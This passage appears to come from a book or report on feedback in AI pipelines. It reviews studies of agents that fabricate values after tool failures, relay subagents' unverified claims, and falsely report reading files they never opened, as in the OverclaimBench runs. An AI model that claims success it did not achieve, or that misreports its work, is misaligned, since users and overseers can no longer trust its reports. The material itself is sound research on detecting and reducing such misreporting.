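In control engineering, an open-loop controller acts without measuring the state of the system it controls, like a toaster that runs for two minutes whatever the colour of the bread. A closed-loop controller measures the state and adjusts its action, like a thermostat that turns off the heating when the room is warm enough. This measurement is called feedback. In a pipeline, feedback is the information that the component writing the report receives about the actual result.

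Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much feedback can help. They measure uncertainty about a system's state by its entropy, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If X is the state of the system and C is the state of the controller, then

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C)

Here ΔH(closed) is the reduction in entropy a closed-loop controller achieves, and ΔH(open) is the most an open-loop controller could achieve. The mutual information, I(X; C), is how much information the controller has gathered about the state. Each bit of information can therefore improve control by at most one bit.

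One of their examples is a system that is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1. The controller can leave the state alone or flip it. If the controller has no information about the state, the final state is as uncertain as the initial one, whatever it does. If it measures the state, it can flip a 1 and leave a 0, so the system always ends in state 0, and one bit of information has removed one bit of uncertainty. If the controller could reset the system to 0 from either state, it would not need the measurement.

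A better image generator is like the reset action because it makes the right picture more likely without feedback. But if its output still varies between attempts, an open-loop pipeline cannot correct the resulting errors. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* makes the corresponding point that an open-loop control system cannot actively compensate for disturbances as they occur.

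For the hard requests in the earlier example, a pipeline without feedback that draws five pictures and delivers the last one still has only a 20% chance of delivering a correct picture. A pipeline that inspects each picture and stops at the first correct one has a 67% chance of success within five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵). In the other 33% of cases, it can honestly report that it failed. This calculation assumes that the inspection never errs and that the attempts are independent, which may be too generous, since ChatGPT drew a two-eared rabbit three times in a row for Davis.

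Davis's conversation was itself a closed loop, with Davis as the measuring instrument, but it ran one picture behind the captions.

### Grades of feedback

Feedback can be more or less informative, and each grade supports a different statement about the result.

| What the coordinating model has | What it can say about the rabbit |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the generator | "I asked for a rabbit with four ears. The generator often gets unusual anatomy wrong, so please check." |
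| A status code showing that the call ran | "The image generator has finished." |
| The returned file, without an inspection | "The generator returned a picture." |
| The file and the result of an inspection | "The picture shows a brown rabbit in a meadow." |
| The file and the result of a test against the request | "The rabbit has four ears, as you asked." |

When the model has received nothing from the generator, it can describe its own actions and forecast the result. The forecast in the table would need some basis, such as the generator's past record.

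An error code is usually good evidence that no result exists, but a success code is much weaker evidence of a good result, because a call can run normally and return something useless. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) tested how agents respond in such cases by replacing the output of 12 simulated business tools with empty, incomplete or malformed data under HTTP status 200, the standard code for a successful web request. The agents treated the data as a real result in 56.6% of 396 valid replies and acknowledged a technical problem in 43.2%.

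The first figure probably overstates the problem. Singh counts "no transactions found" as a fabrication when the tool returned an empty list, but many working databases also return an empty list when there are no transactions. The agent could not tell an empty account from a broken tool, and a bare status code presents the same basic difficulty. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models, which are fairly old by 2026.

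A returned file proves that the generator produced something. The software may give the coordinating model only a file name or ID, which carries no information about details in the picture, such as ears. Even if the picture is in the model's context, the model might not use it when writing its report.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measures whether models use what their tools return. It has 750 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate that require a tool, and 250 that do not. For the questions that require one, a simulated tool returns a value that differs from what a model would probably produce from memory, such as an unexpected share price. Answering with the returned value shows that the model's report depends on the result, while answering with the familiar value suggests that it doesn't. A rule-based program and two language models judged each answer by majority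 vote.

The best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, called the right tool and used its result in 86.33% of the questions that required one. In most of its failures, it did not call the tool (11.80% of questions). It ignored a returned value in only 1.74% and added invented information in 0.13%. Other recent models had a similar pattern, but the older and smaller Llama-3.1-8B ignored the result in 30.43%. For most models, then, getting the result into the context solved much of the problem, though these were short, single-question tasks, and a number in a text field is easier to use than the number of ears in a picture.

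Two further models, mistral-7b and glm-4-9b, made no valid tool calls on these questions, and Soni left them out of the main ranking. In several cases they still gave plausible values and named a tool as the source. A fault in the software that reads tool calls may explain mistral-7b's results. Glm-4-9b is a clearer example of a model presenting an answer as a tool result when no tool had returned one.

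Inspecting a picture produces a general description, which can miss the one feature that matters. A description of a brown rabbit in a meadow may be accurate but leave out the ears, even when the request depends on them. Testing checks the picture against each requirement in the user's request, not the rewritten prompt. A claim of success based on that test is as reliable as the test itself.

In Kaddour and colleagues' programming experiment, reviewing agents could read the finished code but not run the tests. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated an average 73% chance of success, but the true rate was 35%. For all three models, AUROC scores were slightly lower for estimates made after reading the code than for forecasts made before the work, though the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. The results give no sign that reading the code was an adequate substitute for testing it.

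### Fabrication after tool failure

A pipeline can also return a failure signal, an explicit mark that a component did not do what was asked. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this signal affects an agent's report. Its benchmark has 1,024 questions about 16 kinds of fictional internal system, such as banking, stock control and flights. Each question asks for an exact value that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a particular account. The agent has to call the tool, which never returns a usable value, however often the agent tries again.

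In two of the eight types of failure, a server error and a timeout, the response has the status "error". In the other six the status is "ok", but the value is redacted, corrupted, out of date, missing, cut off or in the wrong structure. A judge model labelled a reply dishonest if it presented a value without a warning or blamed an invented restriction, such as a privacy policy. The main results cover the 688 questions that fell within the tool's stated purpose.

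The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave dishonest replies in 10.17% of cases under a neutral prompt and 14.10% under a typical business prompt, which told it to base its answer on the tool's value. The rate was 24.67% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents. Sethi and colleagues also read the standard prompts of nine such frameworks and found that none specifies what a model should do when a tool fails.

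The type of failure made a larger difference than the prompt. Under the business prompt, the model gave no dishonest replies when the status was "error". When the status was "ok", the rate of dishonest replies ranged from 3.5% for values that were cut off to 45.3% for redacted ones. The definition of fabrication includes repeating an unusable value as the answer, so the highest figure may include replies that give the account balance as "redacted", which would mislead few readers. An invented balance is much worse, but the rates do not separate the two.

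A short added instruction required the model to give the retrieval status as OK or FAILED on the first line, before answering. This reduced the rate of dishonest replies from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the 688 replies, 92 improved and one became worse. The same instruction reduced the rate by a smaller proportion with other prompts. In the CrewAI framework, the rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on the eight domains set aside for testing, and in the smolagents framework, it fell from 12.06% to 5.81%.

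Sethi and colleagues attribute the effect to the named failure state, which gives the model something to write other than an answer. Two instructions that told the model to verify the tool's output, but didn't name such a state, left 4.51% and 6.54% of replies dishonest. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because some of the improvement may come from the successful instruction's list of what counts as a failure. The list includes redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape, and it closely matches the failures in the benchmark.

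The study has other limits. It ran the full set of prompts on only one model, although the effect went in the same direction on three others tested with a smaller set. The judge was a model from the same family, and one person checked a sample of 30 labels. Since every tool call failed, the benchmark could not measure how often the instruction would make a model reject a good result.

A failure can also leave no mark in the response. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents on multi-step tasks with real files and databases, and introduced faults into 2,100 runs. When a tool returned partial data that looked complete, the agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 38.3% of runs. When the operating system denied them permission to read a file, they stated a wrong answer as fact in 15.3% of runs and honestly reported the failure in 78.1%. One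 agent received half of the sales records, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

Kaynar and colleagues kept the point of failure fixed and changed only what the tool returned, to separate the effect of the data from that of the task. Misleading partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs and an explicit denial in 16.0%. The independence argument explains why partial data are so hard to handle. Two databases with the same first half would give the agent the same records, and so the same basis for its report, even if the missing records differed.

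These results seem to conflict with those of Sethi and colleagues, who found very few dishonest replies when a value was cut off. The results probably differ because the requested value was visibly missing in their benchmark, while a shortened list of sales records can look complete. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, instructing agents to be honest reduced fabrication after permission errors from 15% to 6%. The instruction did not help after partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%, because the agents could not report a problem they had not detected.

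### The Failure-Transparent Agents benchmark

In all of these tool-failure studies, the model makes a tool call, so its choice of tool or its retries can affect the outcome. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead gave each model a user's request and a fixed record of a tool call that had already failed, and scored only the reply. The scorers had a list of the evidence needed to justify a claim of success. If an attachment was missing, for example, an acceptable reply could ask the user to upload it again but could not summarise it.

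The benchmark has 100 tasks, divided equally among five kinds of failure: unavailable web pages, missing attachments, failed programs, denied permissions and out-of-date data. Some requests are neutral, while others express urgency, suggest the expected answer, press for a choice or ask the model to conceal the failure. Six models each answered every task twice under three sets of instructions, which produced 3,600 replies for human scoring.

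| | Ordinary instructions | Instruction to be transparent | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful reply | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The ordinary instructions called for an accurate and helpful reply. The transparency instruction also prohibited unsupported claims and instructed the model to disclose the limitation. The evidence contract required four labelled fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. For a rabbit picture that never reached the coordinating model, the status could be "image call finished" and the evidence "completion notice only". The limitation could be that nobody had checked the ears, and the next action could be for the user to count them.

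Different requests probably explain why the false success rate was 22.8% in the benchmark, while Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest replies to signalled failures in their main test. Among the first three models tested under ordinary instructions, the false success rate was 85.0% when the request pressed for a choice, also high when it asked the model to conceal the failure, and close to zero for neutral, urgent and expected-answer requests. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the benchmark's mix of requests and is not an estimate of how often agents report false success in ordinary use. Each kind of request also came with different tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the wording.

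The differences between the instructions are more informative, because every model answered the same tasks under all three. Claude Sonnet 5's false success rate fell from 34.0% to 3.0% with the transparency instruction and to zero with the contract. Nemotron Super 3's rate fell only from 26.5% to 20.5% with the transparency instruction, but to 2.0% with the contract. Zhu and colleagues changed the wording, the rules and the format of the reply together, so one cannot tell from their results which of these changes produced the improvement.

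The scorers did not see the model names or the instructions, but they could often recognise the contract from its four fields. Zhu and colleagues do not report checking whether the scorers agreed with each other. As in the study by Sethi and colleagues, every task involved a failure, so a model that always reported failure would have had a false success rate of zero. The usefulness score guards against blanket refusals, but only tasks with successful tool calls could show whether the contract makes models deny successes they have good evidence for.

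## How errors pass from one component to the next

Each component in a pipeline works from what the previous one passed on, so an image generator can follow its prompt exactly and still produce the wrong picture. An early error can go unnoticed through every later step because later components often have nothing to compare their input with.

### Kinds of hand-off error

A component that rewrites a request can drop a requirement. GoT-R1, a research image generator, makes such errors easy to see because it writes a text plan before it draws. The plan lists and describes the objects and gives each one a box that marks its position. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Plan, Not the Decoder*, ran the smaller version of GoT-R1 on 300 prompts about coloured objects and used a program to check that each plan contained every requested colour and at least two objects. For example, a plan for a red car and a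 blue bench would fail if it left out the blue. On the first attempt, 67 of the 300 plans failed.

A pipeline can also add a requirement. Google introduced image generation in its Gemini app in early February 2024 and stopped it from drawing people about three weeks later. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reports that critics had objected to images that misrepresented the race of historical figures. Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explains in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not always produce players of one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as people in a particular historical setting.

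Raghavan does not explain what the tuning changed. If it added a phrase about diversity to the rewritten prompts, the error was already in the text passed to the image model, and the pictures may have matched that text. If it changed the image model itself, the prompts may have been fine. Only comparing the pictures with the user's own request would reveal the error in both cases.

An instruction can be accurate but unsuitable for the component that receives it. A prompt that tells a generator to leave out an object has to name the object, and a generator that responds more strongly to the name than to the word "without" will draw it. This may be why the violins Davis requested without a bridge were all drawn with one, although his record doesn't include the rewritten prompts. Describing what should be there instead, such as strings lying flat on the wood, might work better.

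GoT-R1 had similar trouble with some wordings. Gonuguntla gave it pairs of prompts that described the same layout, such as "a cat on the left of a dog" and "a dog on the right of a cat". Its plans were correct for about 98% of prompts with "left" but only about 54% with "right". It tended to put the first object named in the prompt at the top left. A coordinating model with information about this weakness could avoid much of it by rewording the request.

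A component can also accept an earlier component's wrong output as valid input. GoT-R1's drawing stage receives both the user's prompt and the plan, so it could in principle use the prompt to correct a wrong plan, but it mostly followed the plan. When Gonuguntla swapped the two colours in each plan and left the prompt unchanged, the share of objects with the requested colour fell from 78.8% to 56.1%.

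### Claims that a coordinating model relays

The last kind of hand-off error occurs when a result is reported to the user. Suppose a coordinating model asks a subagent to produce the four-eared rabbit, and the subagent replies that the picture is finished and has four ears. If the coordinating model repeats this to the user, its claim is only as reliable as the subagent's evidence. The reply is real feedback only if the subagent inspected the picture. If it wrote the reply from its instructions, it has supplied another unverified success claim. The wording could be the same in either case, and the user probably couldn't tell that the claim came from a subagent.

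Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a language model released in July, reports that the company asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a near-final draft of the alignment section with internal discussions. Mythos 5 pointed out that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. It added that internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that "the model can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

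Anthropic describes the review as "broadly reasonable" and plans to include subagents in future assessments. A developer has little reason to publish a false remark of this kind about its own product, so the passage is fairly good evidence that the behaviour occurs, though it gives no rate or example. Mythos 5 could use subagents for the review, so the review itself could in principle have relayed unverified claims.

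Anthropic's existing tests might miss this behaviour. One measure in its automated audit, input hallucination, covers cases where a model misrepresents the contents of a file or a tool's output, so it would not cover a model that accurately repeats a subagent's false claim. Another measure, false completion claims, would catch this only if the model judging the transcript could tell that the subagent was wrong. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. This is encouraging, but the result concerns completion claims in general. Smyth and colleagues studied delegation more directly in an experiment that the next section describes.

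### The arithmetic of several steps

Small error rates add up quickly over several steps. Suppose a pipeline has five steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time, and a failure at one step makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. The probability that all five succeed is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

A coordinating model that claimed success every time would therefore be wrong in about 23% of cases, even though each component was right 95% of the time.

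Checks between the steps help a great deal. Suppose a check after each step catches 80% of errors and never rejects a correct output, and the pipeline repeats a rejected step once. A step then succeeds either at the first attempt, or by failing, being caught and succeeding at the second:

0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.988

The probability that all five steps succeed rises to 0.988⁵, or about 94%.

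Alternatively, the pipeline can check only the final result. If this check also catches 80% of wrong results, and the pipeline repeats all five steps once after a rejection, the final result is correct 91% of the time. The table compares the three designs, assuming the pipeline also checks the second attempt and reports failure if it rejects that attempt too.

| | No checks | A check after each step | One check at the end |
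|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 77.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| False success | 22.6% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Honest failure | 0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Average number of steps run | 5 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Average number of checks run | 0 | 5.2 | 1.2 |

The two designs with checks have almost the same rate of false success. Checking after each step mainly saves work, because the pipeline repeats only the step that failed. But it requires a separate test for each kind of intermediate output, while the final check needs only the user's request and the finished picture. The comparison would change if one kind of check were more accurate than the other. Real checks also reject some correct outputs, which the table doesn't include.

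### When the steps are not independent

The 77% figure assumes that the five steps, each 95% reliable, fail independently. If no two steps ever failed on the same request, the error rates would add up to 25%, and all five steps would succeed on 75% of requests. If every step failed on the same difficult requests, all five would succeed on the other 95%. The true figure must lie between these limits. Overlap between the steps' errors therefore raises the overall success rate, but it also concentrates the failures on particular kinds of request.

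Errors shared by a step and its check are much more harmful. If the checking model misreads a request in the same way as the model that wrote the prompt, it will accept the mistake. In the extreme case, where the check shares all of the step's errors, it catches none of them and the success rate stays at 77%. This is a reason for caution when one language model both writes a prompt and reviews it.

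A second attempt may also repeat the first error, as it did with Davis's rabbit. Even if repeating a step never helps, checks can make the pipeline's reports much more accurate. Suppose they still catch 80% of errors. The pipeline produces a correct result only 77% of the time, the same as without checks, but its false success rate falls from 22.6% to 4.2% because it reports failure in the remaining 18.5% of cases.

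Later steps sometimes repair earlier errors, so multiplying the steps' success rates underestimates how often the whole pipeline succeeds. An image generator might draw a sensible picture from a garbled prompt. Two errors can also cancel out, as when a plan reverses left and right and the generator reverses them again.

Errors can also make later errors more likely. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that agents struggle with long-term planning because early errors compound over every later step and there is no correct answer to check a plan against. They contrast this with programming, where tests reveal errors quickly.

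In a small visual example with GoT-R1, Gonuguntla swapped the position boxes in some plans but left the description unchanged, so each plan contradicted itself. Objects appeared in the wrong places, but some pictures also showed duplicated objects, and one showed a hybrid of a man and a giraffe. The contradiction had produced kinds of errors that were in neither the boxes nor the description.

### Planning errors and drawing errors

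Most tests of image generators score only the finished picture, so they can't show whether an error came from the plan or the drawing. Gonuguntla's study was designed to distinguish the two. GoT-R1 is a single model that both plans and draws, whereas ChatGPT in 2024 used a language model and a separate image generator. But GoT-R1 writes its plan as text, so a program can compare the plan with both the prompt and the picture.

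The main test used 300 prompts about the positions of two objects, such as "a cat on the top of a sofa". A program checked each plan by comparing the centres of the plan's two boxes. If the prompt put the cat on the left of the dog, the cat's box had to be further left. A detection program checked each picture by finding the two objects and comparing their positions in the same way. Gonuguntla chose the detection program partly because a common alternative, a model that answers questions about images, gave deliberately reversed layouts a slightly higher score than the originals. In a separate comparison on 240 images, the detection program agreed with the majority of five human raters 81% of the time, so the results below contain some measurement error.

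Of the 192 prompts that specified a direction and produced two checkable boxes, 79.7% had a plan that agreed with the prompt. The drawing stage then put the objects in the planned relation in 93.8% of its pictures. If these rates were independent, the probability of a correct plan followed by a faithful drawing would be

0.797 × 0.938 ≈ 0.748

About 20% of plans were wrong, compared with about 6% of drawings. Multiplying the two success rates gives about 0.75, and the measured share of pictures with the requested relation was 0.750. The match is closer than one should expect, because the first figure comes from 192 prompts and the last from all 300, and the product leaves out any cases where one error cancelled another. The results still support Gonuguntla's conclusion that planning was the weaker stage.

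The larger version of GoT-R1 showed a similar pattern. Under the same strict check, 89.3% of its plans passed on the first attempt, compared with 76.3% for the smaller version. Its drawing stage followed the plan no more reliably, doing so in 92% of pictures, but the share of correct pictures rose to 86.3%. The improvement therefore seems to have come mainly from better planning.

These results may not apply to other systems. GoT-R1's developers trained it specifically to draw from such plans, and Gonuguntla tested no other family of models. In the 2024 version of ChatGPT, the weakness may have been in the image step rather than the text, since its text about Davis's rabbit matched the request and only the pictures were wrong.

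In an earlier version of the project, replacing GoT-R1's plans with correct ones made the pictures worse, the opposite of the later result. Gonuguntla attributes the reversal to self-contradictory replacement plans, an unsuitable scoring method and a test too small to detect the effect. The later experiments used matched comparisons, and the main results held with two more random seeds.

### What a check of the plan can correct

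Replacing a faulty plan takes less time than replacing a faulty picture. GoT-R1 took about 5 seconds to write a plan and about 18 to draw a picture, so Gonuguntla added a program that checked each plan before drawing. If a plan failed the check, GoT-R1 wrote another, up to five times. If every attempt failed, the system used the original plan.

On the first attempt, 229 of the 300 plans passed. Repeated attempts produced an acceptable plan for 48 of the other 71 prompts. The share of pictures with the requested relation rose from 0.773 to 0.823. The starting figure is slightly higher than the earlier 0.750 because this comparison used a new set of plans. For the prompts about colour, the share of correct pictures rose from 0.864 to 0.897.

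The share of acceptable plans rose by 16 percentage points, from 76% to 92%, but the share of correct pictures rose by only 5, probably partly because the program rejected some plans for faults that did not spoil the picture. In a related experiment, Gonuguntla could repair only 40 of 71 rejected plans by swapping the boxes or making a similarly small change. Others may have been rejected because the program found fewer than two objects in the plan, which might not have spoiled the picture because the drawing stage also had the prompt.

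Checking the plan did not catch drawing errors. If the drawing stage puts the objects in the wrong relation in 6% of pictures, about 6% of pictures would be wrong even if every plan were perfect. A text check also finds only the errors it tests for. Gonuguntla's program checked that the plan included every requested colour, but not that each colour belonged to the right object. If a user asked for a red car and a blue bench, a plan with a blue car and a red bench would have passed.

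The same limits apply to a coordinating model that reviews its rewritten prompt before sending it. The model could notice that the prompt for Shane's unicorn specified a clearly visible horn and correct this before any drawing began. But the independence argument implies that the review can't show whether this particular picture is correct.

Changing a plan can make the picture easier to draw. Gonuguntla moved the boxes in GoT-R1's own plans so that they had the right relation and a clear gap between them. This raised the share of correct pictures from 0.750 to 0.857. Most of the gain came from 39 plans that had originally been wrong, and a wider gap brought no further improvement. It could therefore be useful to check whether a prompt suits the generator as well as whether it agrees with the request.

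### Tracing a fault to a component

The most direct way to locate a fault is to replace one component's output with a correct one and run the rest of the pipeline as before. If the final result is then right, that component caused the fault. In the rabbit example, a developer could write a good prompt by hand and send it to the image generator several times. Pictures with four ears would suggest that the coordinating model's prompt caused the error, while pictures with two ears would suggest that the generator did.

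Gonuguntla used this method on GoT-R1. Replacing its plans with correct ones that had large, well-separated boxes raised the share of correct pictures from 0.750 to 0.883, so the original plans caused much of the failure. But when the replacement plans had correct relations and boxes as cluttered as GoT-R1's own, the improvement was only 3 percentage points and could have been due to chance. This makes it harder to tell which stage was at fault, because a cluttered plan can match the request and still be hard to draw. Either clearer plans or a generator that copes with clutter could then correct the error.

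Substitution requires someone to supply a correct input, which can take a lot of work in a pipeline with many components. Another method is to change the input slightly and see which components respond badly. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) develops a version of this method for systems made of several neural networks and applies it to a railway inspection system.

Chowdhury and D'Souza use metamorphic testing, which checks a program without needing the correct answer. The tester specifies a relation that should hold between the outputs for two related inputs. For example, if someone adds artificial fog to a photograph, an object detector may miss some objects but should not find new ones. They give each component its own relations, run the whole system on the original and altered inputs, and record what every component does. They count a test as failed if any component breaks one of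 its relations.

Each component then receives a failure contribution score:

FC = failed tests in which this component broke a relation ÷ all failed tests

Suppose a developer rewords 1,000 picture requests without changing their meaning, and 100 of the tests fail. If the coordinating model's prompt changed in an important way in 70 of those failures, and the objects in the picture changed in 60, the coordinating model scores 0.7 and the image generator scores 0.6. The scores can total more than 1 because both components can fail in the same test.

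A high score is a reason to investigate a component, but it doesn't prove that the component is faulty. If the coordinating model drops "four ears" from one version of the prompt, a generator that follows its prompt exactly will draw a different rabbit and be assigned part of the blame. Chowdhury and D'Souza also note that an early error may break none of the specified relations and become visible only later in the pipeline. They count failures over many tests instead of always blaming the first component that visibly fails. For a particular request, sending the generator the same correct prompt in both versions would show whether the generator was at fault.

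Metamorphic tests also measure consistency, not correctness, so a pipeline that drew two ears for both "a rabbit with four ears" and "a four-eared rabbit" would pass. But they can reveal faults that no one suspected. Gonuguntla's paired prompts about left and right were essentially a test of this kind, and they exposed a large weakness that an average score would have hidden.

### When a later stage notices the problem

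A later component can notice a problem without being able to correct it. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) studied this in a three-stage pipeline that used the language model GLM-5.2 at every stage. A decision stage assessed a case, an audit stage looked for problems in the evidence or the decision, and an escalation stage responded to them. The 60 cases came from a public database of complaints about financial companies in the United States.

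Rahman ran each case with four versions of the evidence: the original, a summary that lost details, a version with parts missing and one with conflicting information. Of the 720 model calls, 713 left usable records. Software checked whether each output had the required format, while the model itself filled in separate fields for whether the stage had succeeded.

A valid format was a poor indicator of success. In the decision stage, 51% of outputs had a valid format with the original evidence and 85% with the compressed summary, but none of the outputs from damaged evidence counted as a success at any stage. Someone who monitored only the format would have wrongly concluded that compression had improved the pipeline.

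The audit stage flagged damaged evidence in all 141 of its validly formatted outputs from the damaged versions, but six of those outputs also carried a false-assurance label: three for compressed evidence, two for missing parts and one for conflicts. The escalation stage then did not recover from the problem in any of its 112 validly formatted outputs.

These results are suggestive, but weaker than the exact counts make them appear. No person checked the labels for success, false assurance or recovery. A stage that accurately reported inadequate evidence may have counted as unsuccessful, although reporting this would often be the right response. Six cases from a single run are also too few to estimate how common false assurance is. Even with the original evidence, the rate of valid formats was low, which suggests that the pipeline had problems before Rahman damaged anything.

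The pipeline's design may explain the lack of recovery. A later stage cannot restore a detail lost in a summary without access to the source, and Rahman did not test whether searching for more evidence or asking a person would have helped. In an image pipeline, the corresponding precaution is to give every checking component the user's original request. A checker that receives only the rewritten prompt may flag it as vague, but it can't infer that the user wanted four ears.

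### Incident reports from working systems

Experiments with deliberate faults can't show how often such errors happen in ordinary use. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, tried to address this with a catalogue of 150 incidents. They took 97 from the public issue trackers and post-mortem reports of 12 open-source projects, and 53 from anonymised reports on company systems. Two researchers classified each incident by its cause and where it began.

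At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt an index of documents with a new embedding model, a program that turns text into lists of numbers for comparison. The component that processed users' questions still used the old model, so the comparisons no longer worked properly. The search continued to return documents, most of them presumably irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them. Each component was running normally by its own measures, and nobody investigated until a user complained nine days later.

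Paul and Nandy classify 51% of the incidents as silent, meaning the system passed its health checks while producing wrong output. People took an average of 4.2 days to detect these incidents, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In 34% of incidents, a failure grew as it passed through later components.

These percentages describe only the collected incidents and are not failure rates for AI pipelines. An incident qualified only if someone had documented its cause and it had affected users or alerted staff. The collection therefore leaves out errors that nobody noticed, which are the ones most likely to accompany a false success claim. The company reports came from a few organisations, and outsiders can't check them. The public reports came mostly from users of two popular toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex.

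At least one of the incidents is doubtful as described. Paul and Nandy write that a threshold of 0.85 became 0.85000000000000001 when passing between a Python program and a TypeScript program, so a test for exact equality failed and the system dropped 23% of its results. But both languages normally store both numbers as the same value, so the test would have succeeded. They may have misdescribed a real fault, but the mistake gives some reason to doubt how carefully they verified the other causes.

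Paul and Nandy's laboratory results are easier to interpret. They built a pipeline with six components, introduced 23 kinds of fault, and ran each 100 times with and without various safeguards. Quality checks between components caught 73% of the silent faults and added a median delay of 0.12 seconds per request. One check compared the language model's answer with the documents it had received. This could catch an invented answer but not an accurate summary of the wrong documents, which required another check on whether the documents matched the question.

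## Why systems claim success against the evidence they have

Some systems claim success even when they have evidence of failure. Shane looked for this in two further tests from the same AI Weirdness post as the unicorn. She asked Gemini and ChatGPT to describe results they had just delivered.

Gemini had generated three plainly visible doves when asked for a magic eye picture. When Shane asked it to describe the image, it said that describing it would give away the solution. It then described a flat pattern of repeating shapes with a three-dimensional dove hidden inside, and gave tips for seeing it. When she uploaded one of the doves to a new chat, Gemini described an ordinary dove and suggested several species.

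Shane also asked ChatGPT to draw the word "BLUFF" in text characters. The result clearly read "BLLk", but ChatGPT replied that the drawing spelled "BLUFF". In a new chat, ChatGPT read the same drawing as "ERROR".

The answers in the new chats suggest different faults. Gemini could describe a dove, so it probably never examined the ones it had generated. Shane's theory is that Gemini used its image recognition model only when the user uploaded a picture. If so, its description was another unverified claim. ChatGPT had access to its drawing, which was text in its own context, but couldn't read it properly in either chat. In the original conversation, the request also supplied a ready answer. Returning a result to a model is therefore not enough for verification if the model doesn't examine the result or can't interpret it.

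These tests prove little on their own. Each is a single trial of a 2024 system, and a drawing made of text is probably unusually hard for a language model, which receives the characters as a sequence rather than a picture. Larger studies of agents give better evidence because an agent's record is mostly file contents and error messages, which a language model can easily read.

### Claims to have read unopened files

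In July 2026, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) relayed a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to check and fix 80 files. The agent said it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11.

Smyth and colleagues measured how often this happens with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. They planted defects in the files so they could also measure what the agents missed.

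| Task | Files to review | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review the configuration of a computer infrastructure | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether payments software is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Check a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Plan a software team's next period of work | 519 | 3 |

Every task was feasible. No tools were broken, and for the eight proprietary models the files always fitted in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can work from at once. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

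To measure reading, a program searched each agent's tool output for lines that occurred in only one file, and counted a file as opened if at least one of its unique lines appeared. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each agent's report with the list of files the agent had and had not opened.

| Report on an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
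|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Disclosed the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

The reports were misleading in 80.4% of the incomplete runs. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof but reported reading all 240 in full. In another, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments software. This was true, but it had opened only 136 of them, and compiling a file does not put its contents into the agent's context.

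Smyth and colleagues found false success claims about as often in runs that had read less than a tenth of the material as in runs that had read nearly all of it. This suggests that miscounting is not the main cause. An agent might lose count after opening 98 of 100 files, but errors of that kind should be most common in nearly complete reviews.

Agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had appeared in their context, but only 1.8% of the time when some or all of the evidence was missing. Reviews falsely described as complete missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for reviews in which the agent had opened every file. Reviews with a disclosed gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers had been warned. Agents miss these defects because they skip files, and the false claim of completeness hides the misses from the user.

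Smyth and colleagues also tested whether subagents would help. Six models did each task 20 times with subagents required and 20 times with them prohibited, for 1,200 further runs.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
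| Misleading reports among all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Requiring subagents made a misleading report less likely overall because more reviews were complete. It did not make the agents more honest about the remaining gaps. The higher rate of misleading reports among incomplete reviews is hard to interpret, since the reviews that stayed incomplete may have been the hardest. The main agent may also have had less evidence. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if any subagent had opened it, but a main agent that receives only a summary can't tell which files the subagent skipped.

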